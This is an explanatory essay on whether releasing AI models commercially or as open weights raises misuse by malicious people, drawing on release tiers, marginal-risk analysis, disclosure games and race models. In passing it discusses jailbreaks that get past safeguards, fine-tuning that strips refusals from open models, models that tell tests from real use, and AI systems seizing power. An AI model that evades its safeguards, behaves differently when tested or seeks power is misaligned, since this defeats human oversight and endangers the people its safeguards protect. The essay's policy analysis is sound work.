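# Whether the commercial release of AI systems increases the risk of misuse by malicious humans

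## What counts as release, misuse and added risk

General-purpose AI models are programs that write text and computer code, make images and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to their models. Others, such as Meta and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba, have let anyone download theirs. Most people use these systems for ordinary purposes, but some use them for fraud, blackmail, fake sexual images of real people or attacks on computers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, found that AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

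Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to harm others. Accidental harm, such as when a chatbot gives bad medical advice by mistake, is a different subject. Release means making a system usable, in any form, by people outside the organisation that built it. Both a paid chatbot subscription and a free file that anyone can copy count as release.

People who argue that commercial release makes misuse worse may have any of three claims in mind, and the claims can come apart:

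1. Wider access adds misuse, because some of the people who gain access are malicious.
2. Access adds more misuse if it comes before anyone has shown that the safeguards work. Safeguards are the measures that block or detect misuse, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans.
3. Developers release early because they sell AI, as opposed to because they are racing rivals.

Release can lead to misuse even without a profit motive or haste. A university could add a great deal of misuse by putting a dangerous model online for free, and criminals could still use a model that a company had tested for a year before selling.

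The claim about motive is the hardest to make precise, because selling and racing usually go together. Bengio and colleagues describe a separate mechanism for each. A company that sells an image generator does not suffer the distress of the people whose faces end up in fake pornography. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the one whose decision caused it an externality, and it would tempt even a monopolist to spend too little on safety. Competitive pressure discourages delay, since a developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar trade-off without selling anything. The two effects would be easiest to separate by studying a seller with no close rival and a competitor with nothing to sell.

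### The steps of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that outsiders may not know exist to systems whose every component is free to download. For misuse, how much control the developer keeps matters most, and four steps capture most of the differences.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can change or withdraw |
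|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | All use | Everything |
| Trusted access | Vetted outsiders | Requests, answers and who is asking, with some exceptions | Safeguards, each user's access, the model itself |
| Hosted access | Anyone who signs up | Requests and answers, often without knowing who is asking or why | Safeguards, accounts, rate limits, the model itself |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads it | Nothing by default | Nothing in copies already downloaded |

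Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Even a model used only inside a company can therefore reach outsiders if someone steals or leaks its weights. Solaiman records that Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for a time before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed weight theft as of December 2025, but they warned that a thief could strip the safeguards from the most capable models and would not have a company's reputation or legal liability to worry about.

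Trusted access is the newest step to become a regular product. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms, according to its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public gets Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Vetted security teams and life scientists can get Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic by default keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. OpenAI has several tiers of access, and its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. It also acknowledges that OpenAI has less visibility into use when a customer's contract rules out data retention or when requests arrive through another firm's platform. OpenAI's application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, acknowledges that identity checks will not prevent all misuse.

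With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's or a vendor's computers, and people use it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. The developer can fix a weak filter for every user at once or switch the model off. Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 for its customers, then restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government gave approval. Developers have less control when they let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples), because fine-tuning can undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

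Releasing a model's weights openly removes nearly all of the developer's controls on misuse. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists monitoring, user bans, later improvements to safeguards, and withdrawal as permanently lost. A download site can delete its own copy but not anyone else's. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that attackers don't need to be skilled, because one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run. The most durable protection is to filter hazardous material out of the training data before release. The missing knowledge is then hard to restore through fine-tuning, though a user can still give the model documents that contain it.

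Developers can also widen access one step at a time, which is called staged release. The Chinese company Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners try the model, then offered broader access and an API, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations.

Developers can charge, or not, at almost any step of release. Anthropic charges vetted users by the amount of text they process, many chatbots are free up to a limit, and profit-seeking companies give model weights away. "Commercial" and "open" are therefore separate variables, and comparing a paid hosted model with a free downloadable one varies both at once.

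### What it would take to establish safety

Developers have only a few kinds of evidence that a system is safe, all of it partial. The claim about timing, however, depends on there being a moment when someone has shown the system to be safe.

Evaluators can test a model's capability by, for example, having it answer laboratory troubleshooting questions or attack a simulated computer network. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Quebec institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) pairs his remark with Anthropic's admission that month that, after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that its public model Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state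 programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Krueger's claim seems too strict for weak models. If experts spend weeks trying to get a model to do a dangerous task and it still cannot do the first step, that is decent evidence that the model is safe in that respect. His claim applies more strongly as models approach the level of capability that worries people, especially now that, as Bengio and colleagues report, models more often distinguish a test from real use.

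Developers can also test the safeguards by paying people to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past them. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. The figure comes from a passage on prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, so it applies only loosely to a malicious user typing requests. But repeated attempts matter in both cases. If each try had the same independent chance of success, a safeguard that stopped 93% of single tries would fail at least once in ten tries about half the time. The percentage of tries blocked therefore means little unless we also know how many tries an attacker gets.

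Test results from a hosted model do not carry over to an open one. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that users can remove an open model's safeguards and add capabilities, so a model that behaves safely under restricted access may not do so once its weights are published. A developer about to publish weights therefore has to test the most dangerous version that somebody else could make from them.

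Monitoring after launch is the remaining source of evidence, and it catches some of what the tests missed. It works only where the developer can see how the system is used, and some harm may occur before monitoring detects it. Even when developers can see a request, they often cannot tell what the user intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could be a request for help repairing the program or breaking into it.

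A release is thus "early" only relative to a stated standard of evidence. Without one, release dates are hard to interpret. Anthropic first judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model with Mythos's abilities, then released a public version with safeguards less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Either better safeguards or a lower standard for sufficiency would explain that interval.

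### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with the best other tools available. For example, a fraudster may use a chatbot to write a scam email, but might have written much the same email without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a six-step procedure for open-weight models. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. Finally, the analyst assesses how easily defenders could respond and states the assumptions.

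Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against this list and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be correct, but cannot by itself establish that open models raise the risk. For instance, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information is also on the web.

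In their own two trial analyses, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for the job and defenders could use AI as well. They judged it considerable for fake intimate images. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open image models let users without any expertise produce pictures of a chosen person on a laptop or even a phone, and people had already used them against real victims.

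These findings describe the situation in February 2024. The low rating for flaw-finding rested on an explicit assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. In April 2026 AISI measured some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. Researchers have also run experiments on uplift, which is how much using AI improves a person's ability to do harm. The complaint about method is less outdated than the ratings, since Tse and colleagues still find that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with existing tools and proprietary models.

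The added risk of an open release depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with no release, with hosted access to the same model, or with what rivals have already published can give a different answer each time. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI compared them with rivals in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), using open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 as well as closed ones. It gave the difference more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do so little after publication. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the benefits of release against the risks and cannot assess dangers nobody has thought of.

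### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people attempt some harmful task. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Without the model 2% succeed, which makes 20 successes. With the model and no safeguards 5% succeed, which makes 50, so release adds 30. Now let safeguards stop 90% of the help. The success rate falls to 2.3% and release adds 3. In general, with $N$ attempts, success rates $p_0$ without the model and $p_1$ with it, and a share $s$ of the help blocked,

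$$\text{added successes} = N\,(p_1 - p_0)\,(1 - s).$$

If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, the attackers already succeed 5% of the time and the release doesn't raise that rate. The new model's safeguards don't prevent any attacks either, because anyone they stop can use the open model. A closed model ends up in this situation once an open-weight model matches it. AISI recently estimated this delay, called the open-weight lag, at four to seven months for cyber skills.

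That figure of zero can be too low, because equally capable models are not always equally easy to use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the processors needed to run one large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, would cost at least 200,000 dollars, though renting them is cheaper at first. If half of the 1,000 attackers could not manage to run the open model, an unguarded hosted release would still add 15 successes. Small additions also add up. Ten releases that each add 3 successes add 30 in total, yet each developer can truthfully call its own share minor. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of this "boiling frog" problem and proposes that companies or regulators first set a tolerable level of total risk, then measure every increase against it.

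The calculation also holds the number of attackers constant. Solaiman and colleagues note that easy interfaces let malicious people with little technical skill use these systems. If release doubled the attempts to 2,000, the guarded model's 2.3% would produce 46 successes, 26 more than before instead of 3. Newcomers would probably be less able than people who would have tried anyway, so 26 is probably too high. The calculation also leaves out the size of each harm. A swindler who goes from writing to a hundred people to writing to a hundred thousand may still count as one success.

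Release can also reduce successful misuse by helping defenders. Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave companies that maintain critical software early access to a restricted model so they would have a head start on attackers. Suppose defenders' use of the model cut every attacker's chance of success by a fifth. Guarded release to the original 1,000 would then leave about 18 successes, fewer than the 20 with no release at all, while unguarded release would leave 40. Open-weight models can also help defenders, who can adapt them and run them on their own machines. According to Tse and colleagues, the net effect depends on whether those defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

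## Models of attackers, defenders and early access

Wider access to a released model could raise or lower the number of successful attacks, because defenders can use the model too. Most of the theory about which effect is larger draws on an older debate over whether people who discover software flaws should publish them.

### What tips the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed the full version of its text generator GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI borrowed a term from computer security when it called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and OpenAI's critics took their arguments from the same field. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published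 their copy to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that such arguments relied on conclusions that hold for software flaws but might not hold for AI.

In their framework, publication helps attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from each other, or if they can't understand or apply it. It most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. The width of the zone depends on what researchers publish. A paper describing a method helps good programmers, while working attack code helps people with almost no skill. An easy-to-use chatbot should widen the zone further.

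The same two considerations apply to defenders, who may already know about a danger or be unable to act on a warning. But defenders also need a fix to exist and to spread. A software vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. In biology, every attempt at a vaccine has failed for some viruses, such as HIV, so research that shows how to make a dangerous virus may help attackers without helping defenders develop a fix. In other fields, a fix exists but spreads slowly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key systems, building by building.

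Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much AI misuse resembles flaws in physical locks, which are hard to fix, more than flaws in software, which can be patched. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. That fraud works because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that a software update can't change. Software that detects fake speech would help only if somebody ran it on ordinary calls, which would mean surveillance, expense and false alarms. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. That still seems right for scams and impersonation. It fits cyberattacks less well, because models now find and exploit software flaws, which are the weaknesses with the best fixes.

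One part of the framework conflicts with the idea of marginal risk. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to set aside the common argument that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it, and to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, count the models already available as part of the baseline. A prediction of a single release's effect has to include what rivals have published, but a rule for all developers shouldn't, because each developer could then excuse its release by pointing to the others.

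Several security writers think restrictions on AI strike the wrong balance between hindering attackers and helping defenders. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, recalls that people had the same fears about Metasploit and Kali Linux, two toolkits for breaking into computers, but both ended up helping defenders more. The think tank CEPA expects determined hackers to obtain comparable models whatever the rules, so restrictions will at best delay them. Rescorla (2026) considers it impractical to stop misuse by sophisticated users. These are good arguments about the most skilled attackers, but many attackers are less skilled, and Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging them all by the most capable. Even the delay that CEPA concedes may give defenders enough time to write a patch.

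### Letting defenders go first

Computer security settled on a compromise in which the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes later. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets how long a flaw stays private and a vendor that responds to that deadline. Publishing at once exposes users before a patch exists, but never publishing removes the pressure on the vendor to write one, since its customers bear much of the harm. The best deadline is therefore long enough for the vendor to write a patch and short enough to make it hurry. The industry norm became 90 days, sometimes with 30 more.

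Researchers have since applied the idea to AI. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed reporting dangerous capabilities early so that defenders could prepare. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed a form of trusted access in which only authorised security researchers could request attack code.

Withholding a model is a bigger step than withholding a single software flaw, because the model can find many flaws. It may also be more necessary. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that keeping a flaw secret until it is patched works only if attackers don't find it independently and can't quickly work out the flaw from the published patch. AI makes both conditions harder to meet. Attackers used to need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack, and now need hours. The defenders' head start therefore depends on who gets the newest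 model first.

Landolt and colleagues built a game around that choice. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has. A step that succeeds with probability $\kappa$ each week takes $1/\kappa$ weeks on average, so the whole sequence takes

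$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\kappa_i}\ \text{weeks.}$$

The table applies this formula to their estimated rates for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, counting one week for shipping.

| Policy for Mythos | Attacker's model | Defender's model | Weeks to a working attack | Weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold it from both | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
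| Release it to both | Mythos | Mythos | 7 | 10 |
| Give it to defenders first | Opus 4.6 | Mythos | 12 | 10 |

On these averages, the patch comes out before the attack only if defenders get Mythos first. Even then, users take about nine more weeks to finish installing it. The full game also includes chance and the possibility that attackers work out the flaw from the patch. In that game, giving defenders a one-generation lead cut the frequency of attacks by about a quarter compared with giving both sides Mythos. Upgrading both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos made attacks about a quarter more frequent and barely changed the defenders' overall losses.

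Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's longer list of steps, but their rates suggest that how much a model improves each side's work also matters. With GPT-4o on both sides, the same formula gives 39 weeks for an attack and 35 for a patch, so the defender finishes first despite the extra steps. The order reversed because the attacker's weekly chance of writing a working exploit rose proportionally more, from 4% to 26%, than the defender's chance of writing a patch, which rose from 9% to 31%. A future model that improved patching more than exploiting could reverse it again.

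The game's best head start for Mythos is 24 weeks, but that figure deserves little trust. GPT-5.1, playing five security experts, guessed the success rates from benchmark results. No public data show what a week of delay costs a developer, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs and used one at which a limited window comes out best. The general finding in favor of early access is more reliable. Across the model transitions they studied, early access came out ahead in 80% to 95% of runs that varied the experts' estimates.

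The game also assumes that attackers stay a generation behind until the developer lets them catch up. But 24 weeks is about five and a half months, which is within AISI's range for how long open-weight models lag, so another developer's open-weight model could end the defenders' head start early.

### Making defenders use the time

A head start is of no use to a defender who does nothing with it. The economist Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, studies this problem with a model of one bank and one attacker, published in August 2026. It works as follows:

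1. The bank's software contains flaws that nobody knows about, and both sides search for them. The bank repairs every flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in.
2. A defensive window gives the bank access to the AI model first, so it can remove flaws before any attack begins.
3. Liability determines how hard the bank works during that time. If it pays for little of the harm from a breach, it has little reason to spend money on searching.
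4. The attacker expects the bank to repair flaws, and so hurries to find one while some are left.

Making the bank pay for all of the harm can be a mistake. More liability makes the bank search harder, which makes the attacker search harder too, and the bank's extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. Partial liability may then be better. A longer early-access window reduces this problem, because the bank does more of its work while the attacker is excluded and can't respond. If the window is long enough, full liability is the best policy. Gans derives these results for a bank that starts with little exposure, so they may not apply to one with decades of neglected software.

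*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) contains a similar race, with an explicit formula that shows how much hurrying matters. Let $m$ be the rate at which the defender finds flaws. Let $K$ stand for how tempting the target is: it rises with the value of a break-in and with the attacker's skill at searching, and it falls with the attacker's costs and with the speed of repair. The attacker's best search rate $x$, and its chance of finding a flaw first, are

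$$x = \sqrt{Km} - m, \qquad \frac{x}{x+m} = 1 - \sqrt{m/K},$$

as long as $m$ is below $K$. Above that point the attacker gives up. Take $K = 16$, an invented value. When the defender's rate is 1, the attacker searches at rate 3 and wins 75% of the time. If the defender speeds up to 4, the attacker speeds up to 4 as well and wins half the time. Had it stayed at 3, it would have won only 43% of the time. At a defender's rate of 9 the attacker slows back down to 3 and wins a quarter of the time, and at 16 it stops. So the hurrying wastes some of the defender's effort, but in this model better defence never makes a break-in more likely.

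Gans finds that the best combination of liability and release timing can involve withholding the model, staging access or releasing it immediately. The more people gain from broad access, the stronger the case for a shorter early-access window and weaker liability. When AI makes both attackers and defenders better at searching, staged access becomes the best choice in more circumstances, though the window need not get longer.

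### When repair is the bottleneck

Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank's software has 100 flaws and the bank gets a new model four months before attackers do. If the bank finds and fixes a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, about 41 are left when attackers get the model. If its engineers can repair only five a month, 80 are left, however fast the model finds them.

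Now suppose that an attacker who gets the model has a 2% chance of finding each remaining flaw, and needs just one. With $n$ flaws left, the chance of a breach is

$$1 - 0.98^{\,n}.$$

The risk is 87% with all 100 flaws, 80% with 80 and 56% with 41. Fixing more than half of the flaws removes only about a third of the risk, because an attacker needs only one of those that remain. To cut the risk to about 10%, the bank would need a window of 13 months at the faster pace of repair or 19 months at the slower one.

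Whether such a window is worthwhile depends on how much everyone else loses by waiting. Suppose a breach would cost 100 million dollars and public access to the model is worth 6 million a month. At the faster pace of repair, the best choice is to wait seven months, which prevents about 52 million in expected losses at a cost of 42 million. At the slower pace, waiting seven months would prevent only about 14 million for the same cost. Repairing all 100 flaws at that pace would take 20 months and prevent 87 million in expected losses, but it would cost 120 million in lost access, so immediate release is the cheapest option. Slow repair is therefore a poor argument for a long window, although people often use it as one.

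If nobody could repair the flaws, waiting would achieve nothing, and the choice would be between releasing the model now and never releasing it. Withholding it would be right if the total value of access were less than the 87 million that release put at risk. The same choice would apply to a model that gave real help with making an untreatable virus, but the loss from release would be much larger.

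All of this assumes that whoever chooses the release date counts everybody's gains and losses. A developer that collected the 6 million a month and paid nothing towards a breach would release on the first day in every case. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that even the developer in their game, which cares about defenders, also weighs its own losses from delay and may choose too short a window. They leave out competition between developers, which could shorten the window further.

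The evidence is mixed on how often the speed of repair limits defenders. In Landolt and colleagues' game, how fast patches are written and tested affects attackers' success more than any of the attackers' skills. But *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that firms with early access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing disclosed more flaws with no detectable slowdown in fixing them, though these firms are probably better staffed than most. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, supports starting with the largest vendors but raises concerns about industrial control systems, medical devices and the software of regional banks. A model may be worse at finding flaws in such unfamiliar code, but an attacker who knows the field could compensate for that.

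Attackers also have bottlenecks. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* notes that even a simple phishing attack involves choosing targets, stealing passwords, getting into a system and laundering the money. If AI automates the emails, laundering may limit how many attacks a gang can carry out. Wider access to AI would then add less harm than one would expect from how much faster the emails become.

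### The case against delay

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the AI Futures Notes blog, opposes delaying the public release of models unless the developer also slows its research and its own use of them. Its main concern is that AI systems, or a few people who control them, might seize power. If a company keeps improving its models in private, outsiders understand less and less of what is coming, and a small group has abilities that nobody else can match.

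The post argues that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over the medium term (roughly one to five years), and is probably harmful in the long term, though it presents the long-term conclusion as far from settled. Its reasoning is that a series of public releases gradually shows people what the models can do and lets a wide range of defenders prepare. A society that has been through many small steps should cope better with the next one than a society that meets several years of progress all at once. And if the worst long-run dangers come from technologies that later AI systems invent, general preparedness will matter more than any particular set of patches.

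This argument is plausible, but the post gives no measurements of how fast societies adapt, and it stresses its uncertainty. It also concedes that the best policy against misuse for some years might be to keep publicly available AI well behind the frontier and give defenders as large a lead as possible. It objects that this policy would be expensive, would take discipline, and could go badly if public capability later jumped sharply.

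A single defensive window is compatible with most of this. If defenders get a few months to fix a known set of flaws and everyone then gets the model, society still adapts, slightly later. Repeated windows create the conflict. A developer that finished a new generation every six months and held each one back for 24 weeks would keep the public a generation behind almost all the time. Landolt and colleagues model one generation at a time, so their result leaves out the harm from that lag.

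The right policy also varies with the kind of harm. An early-access window works well when a small number of organisations can fix the problem for everyone, as browser makers can. No such group exists for voice-cloning scams. Families and company accountants have to learn to call back before sending money, and they are unlikely to learn this from a restricted trial. The case for gradual public release is strongest here, though some people will lose money while others learn. Shevlane and Dafoe add that people who learn to distrust what they hear may also start to distrust true information.

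For biology, *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that a developer could release a model but have it refuse dangerous biological requests. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology than in computer security, and these refusals would deprive few defenders of help. In cybersecurity, refusals would do more damage to defence because defenders and attackers make nearly identical requests.

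The post also criticises proposals to make AI developers liable for harm, because they would delay public release and leave internal use untouched. That objection doesn't apply to the liability in Gans's model, which gives the bank a reason to repair its own software. The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. An employee or executive who used an unreleased model to harm others would be misusing it as much as an outside criminal would, and delaying public release wouldn't stop them. The delay may even help them, since nobody outside the company would have a comparable model for defence.

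## Models of why developers release early

The bank example assumed that whoever sets the release date counts everybody's gains and losses. Real developers may not, because of competitive pressure or because the harm falls on others (an externality). Researchers have modelled these two causes separately. If competition explains early release, a monopolist should wait and a non-profit in a close race should release early. If the externality explains it, the monopolist should release early and the non-profit should wait.

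### Racing without a profit motive

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

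In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1 - e$ if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster, whoever built it. They call $e$ "enmity". When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and when $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $d$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below $s - d$, since it has to make up the difference in capability. Winning that way is worth at most $s - d$. Staying behind is worth $s(1 - e)$, because the leader's AI succeeds with probability $s$. The second team therefore overtakes only if

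$$s - d > s(1 - e), \quad\text{which means}\quad s > \frac{d}{e}.$$

To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety at or below $d/e$, or at 1 if $d/e$ is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues imagine the teams reaching this point gradually, each reducing its precautions in response to the other until the second team no longer gains by overtaking.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the second team could overtake with a safety of almost 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it gets from losing. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

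The result also depends on what the teams know. The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with enmity set to 1 and each team's capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

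Teams that know only their own capability take more risks the weaker they are, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were nearest to the first row, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish benchmark scores for their models, which puts them nearer to the last row. In that row, halving enmity cuts the two-team risk from 42% to 23%.

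These payoffs don't have to be money. Two governments or two charities could have an enmity close to 1 if each feared what the other would do with AI. Two subsidiaries that cared only about money but shared their profits equally could have an enmity of 0, and would then take every precaution.

Scientists, who mostly compete for credit, offer a way to check whether races without sales really produce haste. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, modelled two scientists working on the same problem in secret. The longer a scientist works, the better the result, but the more likely it is that the other publishes first. Whoever publishes first gets a share $a$ of the credit that the work deserves, and the other gets a smaller share $b$. Suppose each knows that the other is in the race and started at most $\Delta$ months earlier or later. Their assumptions then imply that a scientist should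 publish once the work's proportional improvement per month has fallen to

$$r + \frac{a - b}{(a + b)\,\Delta},$$

where $r$ is the monthly rate at which scientists discount future rewards. A scientist with no rival would keep going until the improvement fell to $r$. To take invented numbers, if the runner-up gets half as much credit as the winner and the starting dates are at most six months apart, the second term is 5.6%. Work that would still improve by 5% a month gets published anyway. If the runner-up gets nothing, the term rises to 17%.

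Hill and Stein tested the model on a public database of protein structures, which scores each structure's quality by objective measures. They predicted each structure's importance from what scientists would have known at the start. Structures at the 90th percentile of importance were finished more than two months sooner than those at the 10th, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The link between importance and low quality was weaker among government-funded groups whose job was to fill gaps in the database and who cared less about publishing first. This suggests that the difficulty of working on important proteins is not the whole explanation. In a separate survey experiment, researchers who believed that a project was very competitive also worked faster and made fewer quality checks.

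This is good evidence that people will cut corners to be first even when they have nothing to sell. But the scientists still had something to gain, since credit leads to grants and promotion, and a poor protein structure does not help criminals. The study therefore supports the mechanism but does not measure the size of the effect among AI developers.

Competition can also push an owner who wants to behave well into behaving badly. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that people often blame greed for conduct that competition spreads. Suppose a factory owner dislikes employing children and will give up some income to avoid it. If other factories hire children and cut their prices, the owner's income falls, and the owner becomes willing to give up less of it. Shleifer applies similar reasoning to American universities, which are not-for-profit but take up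 commercial sports and research because they need money to compete for students and staff. The argument implies that a rich AI developer with a comfortable lead can take more care than a struggling one with the same values. Shleifer expects competition to improve ethical behaviour in the long run, because it makes societies richer and therefore more willing to pay for it, but this improvement may come too slowly to affect AI developers' release decisions.

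### Harm that falls on other people

In the race model, a team with no rivals takes every precaution, because nobody can overtake it and the model assumes that a disaster leaves every team with nothing, including the team that caused it. This assumption fits an accident large enough to ruin the developer, but not most misuse, where the developer bears little of the harm.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a single developer with no rivals, so competition can't explain an early release in their model. The developer sells an AI system to households, and the system may harm buyers, non-buyers, or both. Buyers pay less for a system they expect to harm them, so that harm lowers the developer's revenue. The harm to non-buyers grows with the number of users, but they can't avoid it by refusing to buy, and it does not lower the price. The developer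 can release the system to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first to learn how harmful it is. It may well choose the trial, but its choices about testing and release are not the best for society, because it does not fully count the harm to non-buyers.

Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that developers may also release early because they are more optimistic than the rest of society about the risks. Such optimism would lead even a charity with no competitors to release too early. Developers may also believe that they can only learn about the risks by releasing. Guerreiro and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who accepts that the risks are real but thinks "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". An early release is therefore weak evidence of greed or rivalry unless we know what the company's managers expected to happen.

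Optimism also makes the usual economic remedy, a tax on the harm that a system causes, less reliable. The tax will not deter a developer that expects to cause hardly any harm, and the regulator can't correct for this without knowing what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer a two-step rule, in which the regulator first decides whether a system needs a limited trial, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system.

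An example with invented numbers shows how the externality and the race combine. A developer has finished a model and could spend more time on its safeguards. The first month of delay would avoid 40 units of harm from misuse, the second 20 and the third 8. Each month would also lose 10 units of benefit from the model's use. The best delay for society is therefore two months, because the third month would avoid less harm than the benefit it would lose.

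| Who decides | Harm counted in months 1, 2 and 3 | Cost of each month | Months of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 40, 20, 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Firm with no rival, bearing 30% of the harm | 12, 6, 2.4 | 10 | 1 |
| The same firm with a rival | 12, 6, 2.4 | 25 | 0 |
| Non-profit with a rival, counting all the harm | 40, 20, 8 | 25 | 1 |
| The same non-profit, if the rival's product halves the harm that waiting avoids | 20, 10, 4 | 25 | 0 |

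The firm with no rival releases a month early because other people bear 70% of the harm. A rival adds 15 to the cost of each month of waiting, since customers and attention go to whoever releases first, so the firm doesn't wait at all. The non-profit counts the harm to every victim but still releases a month earlier than society would choose.

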